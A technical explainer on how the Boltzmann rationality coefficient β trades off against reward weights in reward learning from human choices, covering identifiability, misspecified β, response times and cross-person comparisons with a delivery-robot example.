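The delivery robot's designers set β to 1 and got weights of −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5. If they had set β to 5 and fitted the same answers by maximum likelihood, every weight would have been five times smaller. The person's choices can't show which version is right, because choice probabilities in the Boltzmann model depend only on the product of β and the weights.

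### The product βw

For a linear reward, every exponent in the Boltzmann formula has the form β w·Φ(ξ). Dividing β by any positive number k and multiplying the weights by k changes none of the exponents, since (β/k)(kw) = βw, so the probabilities stay the same too. All three rows below give trips A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19.

| β | Time weight | Energy weight | Jolt weight | Reward of B minus reward of A |
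|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.2 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.004 | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A jolt is worth 25 seconds in every row. More answers would make the product of the rationality coefficient and the weights more precise, but would not help separate the two. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited choices cannot determine the scale of people's preferences if the consistency of those choices is unknown.

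The product of β and a weight is the change in an option's log-odds of being chosen per unit of the feature. For time it is −0.02 per second, so making a trip 50 seconds longer lowers its log-odds by 1 and multiplies its odds by 0.37. Designers who disagree about β will still agree on this product.

A Bayesian method can put a prior on both β and the weights and report an estimate of each. The answers update the belief about the product of β and the weights, but for any given product, the prior alone determines the belief about how it splits between the two.

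### Tasks with several steps

In a sequential task, β also affects how much a person expects to gain later, so it is less obvious that the scales cancel. One common model is the maximal causal entropy model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the soft value of the action, which counts the reward now and the value of what follows, given that later choices will be noisy too:

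Q(s,a) = average of [ r + γ (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s′,a′)) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. Multiplying both sides by β gives

βQ(s,a) = average of [ βr + γ ln Σ exp(β Q(s′,a′)) ]

Now β appears only in the products βr and βQ. The equation has exactly one solution, so two people with the same βr have the same βQ and behave identically.

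Suppose the person steering the robot first chooses between trip A and a road that later forks into trips B and C. With β = 1, the soft value of the forking road is ln(exp(−8.5) + exp(−9.5)) = −8.19, compared with −9 for trip A, so the person takes the forking road with probability 0.69. With β = 5 and weights one fifth as large, the values are −1.64 and −1.8. The gap between them shrinks by the same factor that β grows, so the probability is still 0.69. Raising β to 5 without shrinking the weights would raise the probability to 0.92.

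Ramachandran and Amir's model, which assumes that the expert judges actions as if all later choices will be optimal, has the same property. Multiplying every reward by k leaves the optimal actions unchanged and multiplies the differences in value by k. Dividing β by k cancels that scaling.

### What the data can identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much a learner could know with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They proved that when β is given, the policy of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward up to two kinds of change:

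- **Redistribution over next states** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.
- **Potential shaping** adds γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for each step, where F is any function of the state (zero in terminal states).

Both can affect named features. Suppose the robot's jolts all come from kerbs, and each kerb causes a jolt half the time. A weight of −0.5 on jolts gives every action the same average reward as a weight of −0.25 on kerbs, so we cannot tell from demonstrations which one the person minds. Potential shaping would affect a feature such as metres of progress towards the front door. Without discounting, every trip from the depot to that door has the same total progress, so the feature's weight does not affect which trip is chosen.

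Multiplying the reward by a constant is not on the list, because a known β fixes the reward's scale. If β is unknown, the scale cannot be determined either. Restricting the reward to a few named features often rules out the other changes, but it cannot rule out this one, because the weights kw give a linear reward in the same features as w.

Skalse and colleagues also cover comparisons between complete trips. The table adds the case of an unknown β and leaves out rewards for steps that no trip can reach.

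| Data | Undetermined if β is known | Undetermined if β is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational policy | redistribution, potential shaping | also the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of trips | a constant added to every trip's reward | also the scale |
| Noiseless comparisons of trips | does not apply | the constant, the scale and sometimes more |

Comparisons with Boltzmann noise are more informative than noiseless ones. If a person compares trips A, B and C in pairs and always picks the better one, the answers show only that B is best and C is worst. When the person makes Boltzmann errors, the error rates also show that B beats A by as much as A beats C, even if β is unknown. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds.

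When β is unknown, noisy comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Skalse and colleagues show that the same is true of choices between lotteries over trips, such as choosing between A for certain and a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of C.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of how little behaviour alone can settle. A modeller who may assign any reward to any action can always set it to the logarithm of the action's probability, which fits the behaviour perfectly. For trips A, B and C this gives −1.18, −0.68 and −1.68, the original rewards plus 7.82. In a task with several steps, the result also absorbs the value of future states. (Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, so their β is not the rationality coefficient.)

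Allowing a negative β, which describes a person who tends to pick the worse option, would make the signs of the weights impossible to recover as well. A β of −1 with weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same probabilities as the original. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. They showed that an algorithm that learns the reward and the model of behaviour together, and prefers simple explanations, will always have degenerate solutions available.

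### Two treatments from game theory

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) address the unknown scale directly in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. They study two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(expected payoff/τ), where τ is the temperature, 1/β. The payoff is a weighted sum of known features with weights θ. Taking logarithms of the ratios between action probabilities gives a set of linear equations,

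Xθ = τy

where X contains differences in average features and y contains the logarithms. Multiplying θ and τ by the same number leaves the equations true. As Virk and colleagues put it, highly rational players in a low-stakes game look the same as highly irrational players in a high-stakes one.

They resolve this by assuming that the length of θ is known, and usually set it to 1. Their estimator has three steps:

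1. Count how often each player takes each action, and build X and y from the frequencies.
2. Find θ/τ by least squares.
3. Choose τ so that θ has the assumed length.

They prove that this assumption determines θ and τ uniquely if and only if X has as many independent columns as there are features and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The errors in both estimates then shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N observed rounds.

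The third step calculates the temperature from the assumed length of θ, which cannot be checked against the data. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the direction of θ is still right. They tested this on games with 20 actions per player, 8 features, a true length of 5 and a true temperature of 2. The error in direction stayed low as they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true value. Over that range, their formula gives temperatures from 0.2 to 20.

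Fixing the length of the weights also makes the estimate of β depend on the features' units. The robot's product βw has a length of 0.51 when time is measured in seconds, 1.30 in minutes and 72 in hours. If the designers fix the weights' length at 1, these lengths become the estimates of β. The same choices would then make the person appear about 140 times more rational when time is measured in hours than when it is measured in seconds.

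Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) handle feature size differently in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. In their games, a leader such as a ranger patrol commits to a strategy, and a follower such as a poacher responds with some noise. The follower's rationality coefficient is η and its reward weights are ω. They assume that no feature vector is longer than 1 and say that this loses no generality. If the longest vector has length R, one can divide the features by R and multiply η by R:

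η ω·Φ = (ηR) ω·(Φ/R)

The follower's behaviour and the weights ω are unchanged. The rescaling rule for features would instead have multiplied ω by R and left η unchanged. Both approaches are valid because the factor R can be applied to either η or ω in their product.

When time is in seconds, trip A has the longest feature vector of the robot's three trips, with a length of about 301, so Bergerault and colleagues' convention would raise β from 1 to 301. When time is in minutes, trip C has the longest vector, and β would be 40. The coefficient can therefore be large just because the original features had large numerical values.

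### When choices are perfectly consistent

Even with β fixed at 1, the size of the weights has no finite estimate if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the person answers ten questions comparing trips A and B and ten comparing A and C, and picks the better trip every time. With the original weights, the reward gap is 0.5 in both comparisons, so multiplying those weights by k gives each answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.5k)).

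| k | Probability of each answer | Probability of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.00008 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.999 |

The probability of all 20 keeps rising towards 1 as the weights grow, so maximum likelihood gives no finite weights. Statisticians call this separation. It is the case mentioned earlier in which the likelihood has no maximum, so the size of the fitted weights depends partly on whatever keeps them finite.

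A single mistake makes the estimate finite, but one more can still change it substantially. If the designers keep the exchange rates fixed and fit only k, one wrong answer in 20 gives k = 5.9 and two give k = 4.4, so the second mistake lowers every weight by a quarter.

Theoretical work has to either exclude nearly consistent behaviour or accept larger error bounds for it. Virk and colleagues assume that every action has at least some minimum probability, because the logarithms in y become unstable when an action is very rare. Bergerault and colleagues note that the error bounds for earlier methods of this kind grow with the inverse of the smallest action probability, which in the worst case is proportional to exp(2ηS), where S is the largest allowed length of ω. This factor is 7.4 when ηS is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. It depends only on ηS, so changing how the scale is split between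 η and S would not reduce it.

### Tolerance as a kind of temperature

Some methods have no temperature and instead accept any reward function under which the expert does nearly as well as possible. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) measure the expert's shortfall, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the expert earns. They accept a reward function if the shortfall is at most a threshold Δ.

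Their example is an expert who always eats a muffin, likes cake almost as much, and hates the vegetable soup. The first three rows below are theirs, and the fourth is the third divided by 200.

| Reward function | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Slightly wrong | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed and shrunk | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

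A threshold of 0.01 accepts the slightly wrong reward and rejects the reversed one, as intended. But it also accepts the shrunken version, which still ranks soup first. Multiplying a reward by k multiplies the shortfall by k, so a threshold is meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed.

The average shortfall in reward is closely linked to temperature. With β = 1 and the original weights, the modelled person's choices among the three trips earn 0.34 less reward than trip B on average. With β = 5 and weights one fifth as large, they earn 0.068 less. The derivation by Jeon and colleagues, mentioned earlier, obtains β from a tolerance for this kind of shortfall.

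### Feedback under a known reward

To separate β from the weights, designers need more than the person's choices under an unknown reward. One option is to give the person a reward function and ask them to choose according to it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* with four known rewards, collecting feedback five times on each. β is then the only unknown, so they pick the value that makes the feedback most probable.

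The robot's designers could tell the person to score trips with weights of −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5, and then ask them to choose between A and B. If the person picks B 92% of the time, the log-odds are 2.44. Dividing by the known reward gap of 0.5 gives β = 4.9. To recover w, the designers would then take the product βw from the person's own preferences and divide it by 4.9.

This assumes that people are equally noisy when following instructions and when expressing their own preferences. Someone who has to add up unfamiliar penalties may make more mistakes than someone who knows which trip they like. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose the method for simplicity over practicality. They mention the alternative of estimating β from ordinary feedback by averaging over possible rewards, but the scale would then come from the prior on those rewards.

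### A weight known from elsewhere

If the designers know one weight, they can calculate β and the other weights from the product. Suppose the person pays 1 cent for every kilojoule the robot uses and cares about energy only because of this charge. If reward is measured in cents, the energy weight is −1 cent per kilojoule. The product for energy is −0.1, so β is 0.1 (in units of 1/cent), and the other weights are −0.2 cents per second and −5 cents per jolt.

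These numbers match those from fixing the energy weight at −1 by convention, but now they are amounts of money. The rationality coefficient also has a unit. Making a trip better by 10 cents multiplies the odds of choosing it by 2.7.

Sometimes the whole reward is known. Rawat and Rust mention a serving player who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. They use this known reward and the player's choices to learn what the player believes will follow each action. Also estimating β from those choices would require further assumptions about the player's beliefs.

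### Response times

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, from psychology, describes choice and response time together. In this model, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate v, equal to the difference in reward, while fluctuating randomly. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary at a or −a. A more cautious person has a larger a, so they answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

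Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

P(better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean response time = (a/v) tanh(av)

The first is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a, and it depends only on the product av. The second also depends on the ratio a/v. Doubling a and halving v doesn't change the choice probabilities, but it makes the average response take four times as long.

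Suppose the person picks B over A 62% of the time and takes 6.1 seconds on average. The log-odds of picking B are 0.5, so av = 0.25. If each choice of B scores +1 and each choice of A scores −1, the average score is 0.245, and dividing it by the mean time gives v/a = 0.04. Together, these give v = 0.1 and a = 2.5, so β is 5 and the robot's weights are one fifth of the original ones.

This answer depends on another normalization. The formulas assume the random fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time, so the choice of time unit affects the result.

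| Information used | β | Time weight | Energy weight | Jolt weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, with β set to 1 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Choices and response times in seconds | 5 | −0.004 | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Choices and response times in minutes | 0.65 | −0.031 | −0.15 | −0.77 |

Changing the unit of time from seconds to minutes multiplies the weights by √60, or about 7.7, and divides β by the same number. *Time will tell* (2018) treats the size of the fluctuations as a separate parameter and assumes only that the drift has the same sign as the difference in utility. In that more general model, response times cannot determine the scale of the weights without a further assumption.

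If the person spent another 2 seconds reading each question and the designers counted that time as thinking, the estimate of β would also rise, from 5 to about 5.8. Sawarni and colleagues note that this reading delay may vary with the text in language tasks. They set a to 1 in their main analysis, and when a is unknown, their method learns the reward divided by a.

Response times are especially useful when choices are nearly perfect. With a = 1, a person picks the better option more than 99.99% of the time whether the reward gap is 5 or 10, but takes half as long on average when the gap is 10. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error from choices and response times together grows only polynomially.

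Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from the responses of many anonymous people, each of whom may answer only once. They use the fastest responses because drift has little effect over a very short time, so how often people answer that quickly depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. In simulations, their estimates of average preferences were only moderately worse than those made with the true boundary.

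Their test on real data could not check the scale, because the true boundary was unknown. The data were 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The test compared only the direction of the weights. Agreement with the target reached 0.998 with their method and about 0.994 with choices alone. The method also assumes that everyone shares one boundary, which amounts to assuming a common β.

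### Two sources with the same weights

If two kinds of data reflect the same weights, combining them identifies the ratio of their rationality coefficients but not the coefficients themselves. Suppose that the products of coefficient and weight for three features are −0.01, −0.05 and −0.25 in demonstrations, and −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5 in comparisons. With shared weights, the person is twice as consistent in comparisons as in demonstrations. Coefficients of 1 and 2 fit the data, but so do coefficients of 5 and 10 with weights one fifth as large. Measuring either coefficient under a known reward would determine the other. If the two sources imply different exchange rates, that is evidence against the assumption that they share the same weights.

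The same applies to several people who want the same thing. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, and call it unrealistic to assume that β is known. In one of their examples, three professors with rationality coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50 compare research papers whose relevance is 8, 5 or 1, depending on the category. Multiplying the coefficients by 10 and dividing the relevance scores by 10 would not change the probability of any answer.

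Even the ratios are hard to estimate in this example. The first professor answers at random, so those answers give no information about the papers. The third prefers a paper of relevance 8 to one of relevance 5 with odds of exp(150) to 1, so in practice the answers would be the same whether the coefficient was 50 or 500.

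## What happens when the rationality coefficient is set wrongly?

Published advice on β seems to conflict. Wu and colleagues set it to 1 "without loss of generality" in their roundabout study, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls 1 the usual assumption. But Ghosal and colleagues find that overestimating β can have "dire effects" on the learned reward.

The effect of a wrong rationality coefficient, β, depends on how the method treats the size of the reward weights. If the weights can take any size, a wrong β changes only their size. If the method fixes the length of the weight vector or penalizes large weights, a wrong β changes the ratios between weights, and therefore the exchange rates between features.

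### When a wrong β is harmless

Choices depend only on the product βw, so a method with free weights can compensate for any positive β without changing the exchange rates.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in sequential tasks with unlimited data, a learner that correctly assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational but uses the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Any other mistake about the person's behaviour can make the ranking wrong. A wrong discount factor, for example, can change even which policy ranks best.

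The proof requires that the assumed model can reproduce the observed behaviour. Limiting the rewards to linear ones meets this condition as long as some linear reward can reproduce that behaviour. Fixing the length of the weights usually breaks the condition, because that length may not match how consistent the person actually is.

The error in β must also be the same factor for every answer, or the ratios between the fitted weights will be wrong. Suppose a customer's effective weights are 0.3 per minute saved and 0.3 per jolt avoided, so avoiding a jolt is worth saving one minute. If the designers assume β = 1 for questions about time but 0.5 for questions about jolts, the fitted weights are 0.3 and 0.6, and avoiding a jolt seems to be worth saving two minutes. Methods that vary β between answers, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes, therefore need the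 relative values of β to be right even when the weights are free.

### Fixing the length

Suppose the designers ask this customer many questions. Half compare two trips that differ only by 4 minutes, and half compare two trips that differ only by one jolt. The customer picks the faster trip 77% of the time and the smoother trip 57% of the time.

If the weights can have any size, assuming β = 1 gives 0.3 for both, and assuming β = 0.2 gives 1.5 for both. If the weight vector must have length 1, only β = 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.424 can reproduce both percentages. The table shows the most probable weights of length 1 for three values of β.

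| Assumed β | Weight per minute | Weight per jolt | Value of one jolt | Predicted choice of faster trip | Predicted choice of smoother trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 12 s | 69% | 51% |
| 0.424 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 60 s | 77% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 179 s | 78% | 72% |

When β is too high, the model assumes the person answered more consistently than they did. A shorter weight vector would correct this, but the constraint rules this out, so the extra length has to go to one of the features. The time questions involve 4 units, so raising the time weight would quickly make the predictions too confident. The jolt questions involve only 1 unit, so the same increase in the jolt weight worsens the fit less, and most of the extra length goes there.

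When β is set too low, a weight vector of the allowed length predicts less consistent choices than the person makes. The method then assigns the available length to the weights that most improve the predictions. Each unit of time weight changes the log-odds four times as much as a unit of jolt weight, so time gets nearly all of the length.

The distortion grows without limit as β rises. At β = 5, a jolt seems to be worth 16 minutes. As β falls towards zero, the jolt's apparent value approaches 4 seconds, which is the rate implied by the average difference between chosen and rejected trips.

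Assuming the wrong positive β does not change the direction of the estimated weights if the feature differences in the questions are spread equally in every direction. Let x be the feature difference between two trips and p the probability that the person picks the first. The average log-likelihood of an answer is p × βw·x − ln(1 + exp(βw·x)). With equally spread differences, the second term averages to the same number for every w of length 1. The average of px points along the true weights, so the first term is largest when w also points that way. Real questions rarely have this symmetry, especially when features have different units or an algorithm picks the questions.

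### A maximum length, and the choice of units

Many methods only require the weight vector to have a length of at most 1. With enough answers, overestimating β then does no harm in the example, because the correct weights at β = 1 have a length of 0.424, which is within the limit. Underestimating β still distorts the ratio, because the correct weights at β = 0.2 have a length of 2.1, which is over the limit.

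Whether a given β is too high or too low depends on the units. The next table uses the same answers, with an assumed β of 1 throughout.

| Unit of time | Correct β for weights of length 1 | Value of a jolt, length exactly 1 | Value of a jolt, length at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 0.30 | 200 s | 60 s |
| Minutes | 0.42 | 179 s | 60 s |
| Hours | 18 | 1,050 s | 1,050 s |

A β of 1 is too high when time is measured in seconds or minutes and far too low when it is measured in hours. Designers who keep the default of 1 but change a unit may therefore reverse the direction of their error without noticing.

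*Asking Smarter Questions* reports a related side effect of limiting the length of the weight vector. In some of its simulations, the robot told a simulated person to attend only to features that earlier demonstrations had taught poorly. As the weights on those features grew, the weights on the well-taught features shrank to stay within the limit, although none of the new answers concerned them. When one feature had been taught poorly, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. Underestimating β would make this worse, because the same answers would then require larger weights.

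Methods that treat answers as noiseless, like the one Shi and Knox use, avoid the issue even when the length of the weight vector is fixed. They have no β, and lengthening a vector never moves it across the boundary that an answer sets.

### Penalties

A penalty on large weights also makes β matter. Wu and colleagues' phrase is accurate for the likelihood, but they add an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wᵢ|, during training. In terms of the effective weights v = βw, this penalty is (λ/β) Σ|vᵢ|, so doubling β has the same effect on v as halving λ.

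Suppose the designers measure time in minutes, don't fix the length of the weight vector, and subtract 0.02 times the sum of the weights' absolute values from the average log-likelihood per answer.

| Assumed β | Value of one jolt |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 s |
| 1 | 29 s |
| 2 | 45 s |

At β = 0.5 the jolt weight is exactly zero, so a reader would conclude that this customer does not mind jolts. The designers can set β to 1 without losing anything if they then tune the penalty strength λ, because every combination of β and λ has an equivalent with β = 1. The choice of β does matter if they copy λ from a study that used a different β.

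### Tests in grid worlds

Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β on a 10 × 10 grid with tiles in four colours. The reward is a weighted sum of the number of steps on each colour. All 1,000 candidate rewards have weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, so the learner cannot offset a wrong β by scaling the weights. Their results therefore don't contradict the theorem about free rewards.

They simulated three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway through a trip. In each run, the learner first fitted β on known rewards, then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

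The main measure was regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses:

regret = 1 − (R_learned − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

All three quantities are scored with the true reward. If random behaviour earns 2, the best policy earns 10, and the learned policy earns 8, then the regret is 0.25.

When feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much lower regret than a default of 1 and did about as well as the true β. When the person was more consistent than the default implied, using the default added little regret. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that designers who can't estimate β well should err on the low side.

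### Why overestimation raised regret more

Part of their explanation is that a higher β makes the learner more confident, because the same few answers concentrate its belief on fewer rewards.

A higher β also makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose the robot's original customer picks trip A over trip B, although B is better by 0.5. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 0.38 if β is 1 and 0.007 if β is 10. In general, the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls at least exponentially with β. With only five pieces of feedback, one mistake can rule out the true reward.

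The survey describes a remedy from Christiano and colleagues, who assume that a person answers completely at random 10% of the time and follows the Boltzmann model otherwise. Each answer in a comparison then has a probability of at least 0.05, and the mistaken choice of A has a probability of 0.056 at β = 10.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe with a person who never errs, because the true reward is then among the most probable ones for any β. But the true reward is not always among them when all candidate weight vectors have length 1. If the only question compares a faster trip with a slower one, the most probable weights give time all the weight for any β above zero, however much the person minds jolts. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. The simulations still support using a low β, but only for regret.

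Jeon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for a different coefficient, which describes how well a person chooses between types of feedback, such as correcting the robot and switching it off. Regret was high when the learner assumed that this choice was rational but it was random. When the choice was moderately rational, using a somewhat wrong coefficient barely changed the learner's beliefs. The true value did not always give the lowest regret, so low regret does not show that a coefficient is correct.

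### People with systematic biases

A single β describes how noisy someone's choices are, but people also err in consistent directions. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, overly optimistic or biased in other ways, in small random environments with 64 candidate rewards. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 sometimes gave the true reward a lower probability after seeing their behaviour than before.

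In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than the Boltzmann learner.

Ghosal and colleagues tested similar biases and got better results from a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. When demonstrators were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. For short-sighted demonstrators, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 also helped, and raising it to 5 hurt.

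These results suggest that the high β, as well as the wrong type of model, caused some of the damage in Chan and colleagues' tests. A learner with a very low β stays close to its starting beliefs, so it cannot do much worse than if it ignored the person. But a low β does not correct the bias. For optimistic people, fitting β gave no improvement, and the best-fitting value varied considerably between rewards, so a value calibrated on some rewards could be wrong for others.

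### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each participant saw how many points every colour was worth and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the participant did nothing. Comparing was easy because participants had no time limit and saw a count of the steps on each colour.

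For each reward, the learner fitted β on the other four and then inferred the fifth, which made 35 trials in all.

| Feedback | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | better | 0.0001 |

Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little noise to model. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose the type of feedback, because β then affects both which feedback it selects and how it interprets the response.

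The 35 trials come from seven people, so the p-values are too small if the tests treated the trials as independent. The participants also followed instructions in every trial, including the ones the learner treated as unknown. The study therefore shows that β can carry over from one set of instructions to another, but not that it carries over to people's own preferences.

Simulations separated β's role in choosing the type of feedback from its role in interpreting that feedback. In one, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose the type of feedback was particularly important there, because the default made comparisons look less useful than they were. In another, the default of 10 overestimated all three coefficients, and using the right values to interpret the feedback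 mattered more than using them to choose its type.

### Low regret with wrong ratios

The advice to err on the low side is about the robot's behavior, and a robot can behave well even with badly distorted weights. In the example with minutes and jolts, assuming β = 0.2 makes a jolt worth 12 seconds when its true value is 60, so someone reading the weights would be wrong by a factor of five. But if every available shortcut saves at least 5 minutes per extra jolt, the robot rightly takes the shortcut under either value and has zero regret. It chooses wrongly only when a shortcut saves between 12 and 60 seconds per extra jolt.

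Setting the coefficient too low or too high can distort the ratios between weights. The correct value is 0.424, and 0.2 and 1 are each off by a little more than a factor of two. With the weight vector's length fixed at 1, using 0.2 makes the exchange rate wrong by a factor of five, and using 1 makes it wrong by a factor of three. These figures assume many answers. With only five, as in the grid worlds, overconfidence after a single mistake may be the greater danger.

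A wrong β may also have had less effect on the direction of the weights in the grid worlds than it would with other features. If the four colours are about equally common, their step counts vary by similar amounts, which reduces the effect. Features such as seconds and jolts, by contrast, can differ in spread by a factor of a hundred or more.

Ghosal and colleagues measured error in the weights as the squared distance between the true vector and the average of the learner's beliefs. Underestimating β increased this error even where regret stayed low. They attribute the difference to rewards that differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. Another possible cause is that a low β leaves the learner uncertain, which shortens the average vector. The measure therefore does not show how far the ratios were off, since if the true vector has length 1, a vector with the right ratios but half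 the length has a squared error of 0.25.

### Setting β in practice

The simplest way to preserve the ratios between weights is to fit free weights first, then rescale them. In the example, this gives weights of 0.71 and 0.71 whatever β the designers assumed. Fixing the length of the weight vector and estimating β from the same answers is equivalent, and gives β = 0.424. According to the survey, estimating β requires a known calibration reward, but this is true only when the weights are free.

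Calibration is more useful when answers are scarce or contain almost no mistakes, because unconstrained weights can then become very large or unstable. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues recovered β with average errors of about 0.05 to 0.06, but precision depends on the questions. If the robot's designers calibrate on 20 comparisons of trips A and B, and the person's true β is 4.9, the standard error is about 1.6.

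The calibration reward must also be on the same scale as the candidate rewards. The robot's calibration weights of −0.02, −0.1 and −0.5 have a length of 0.51. If they yield a β of 4.9, the equivalent β for candidate weights of length 1 is 4.9 × 0.51 ≈ 2.5. The scale of the scores shown to people matters for the same reason. If the designers multiply every penalty by 100 to avoid decimals and people answer as before, the estimate of β falls from 4.9 to 0.049.

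In simulations, researchers choose the noise level. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scaled each known reward until the mean choice probability was 0.9, which made the noise comparable between tasks. This scaling is equivalent to choosing a separate β for each task.

Designers can also check for a wrong β by comparing predicted and observed choices separately for each kind of question. In the example with β = 1 and a fixed length, the predicted rate for time questions is 78% and the observed rate is 77%. For jolt questions, the predicted rate is 72% and the observed rate is 57%, a gap that is very unlikely to arise by chance with 200 such answers.

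## Can weights be compared between people and datasets?

Suppose the delivery robot's designers fit weights separately for two customers, Ana and Ben, who answer the same questions, and set β to 1 for both. Without their minus signs, Ana's weights are 0.02 per second, 0.1 per kJ and 0.5 per jolt. Ben's are double, at 0.04, 0.2 and 1. Both would accept 25 extra seconds to avoid a jolt, but Ben picks trip B over trip A 73% of the time and Ana 62%.

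Ben seems to care twice as much about everything, but choices depend only on the product of β and the weights. Ben may have the same weights as Ana and a β of 2, or somewhat larger weights and a somewhat larger β. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes the same problem in marketing. A larger weight on price in one market may mean that buyers there are more sensitive to price, or only that they choose more decisively, and a firm that confuses the two may adopt the wrong strategy.

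### The scale parameter

Economists call the counterpart of β the scale parameter. Their version of the Boltzmann model adds a random term to each option's reward, representing the influences that the observer cannot see. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, give the link between β and the spread of this term, which in this notation is

β = π / (√6 × standard deviation of the random term)

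A β of 1 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 units of reward, and a β of 2 to 0.64. Some papers use "scale" for the spread of the noise rather than for β, so a larger scale can mean either noisier or steadier choices.

Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that people who respond more to factors outside the model get smaller weights, so a small scale parameter doesn't necessarily mean that someone chose carelessly. If Ana also cares whether the robot passes a school, but no feature records this, her choices look more random and all three of her weights come out smaller. Adding the missing feature would make the other weights larger, even though her preferences are the same. Two datasets with different features can therefore give the same person weights of different sizes.

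### Swait and Louviere's test

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, observed that marketing researchers often compared weights between datasets without a proper test. They proposed a test of whether a single scale factor can account for all the differences between two sets of weights.

Davis and colleagues apply the same logic to simulated choices by two groups of 5,000 people, with four features. The test uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the observed choices. It works as follows:

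1. Fit weights to each group separately. The log-likelihoods are −5,441.26 for group A and −5,487.79 for group B, which add up to −10,929.05.
2. Fit one set of weights to both groups, but multiply them by a free number, the relative scale, for group B. The best relative scale is 0.32, and the log-likelihood is again −10,929.05 after rounding.
3. Test whether preferences are equal. Twice the loss in log-likelihood between steps 1 and 2 is 0.02. Separate fits use eight weights and the pooled fit uses four weights and a relative scale, so the test has three degrees of freedom. The loss would have to exceed 7.81 to reject equality at the 5% level.
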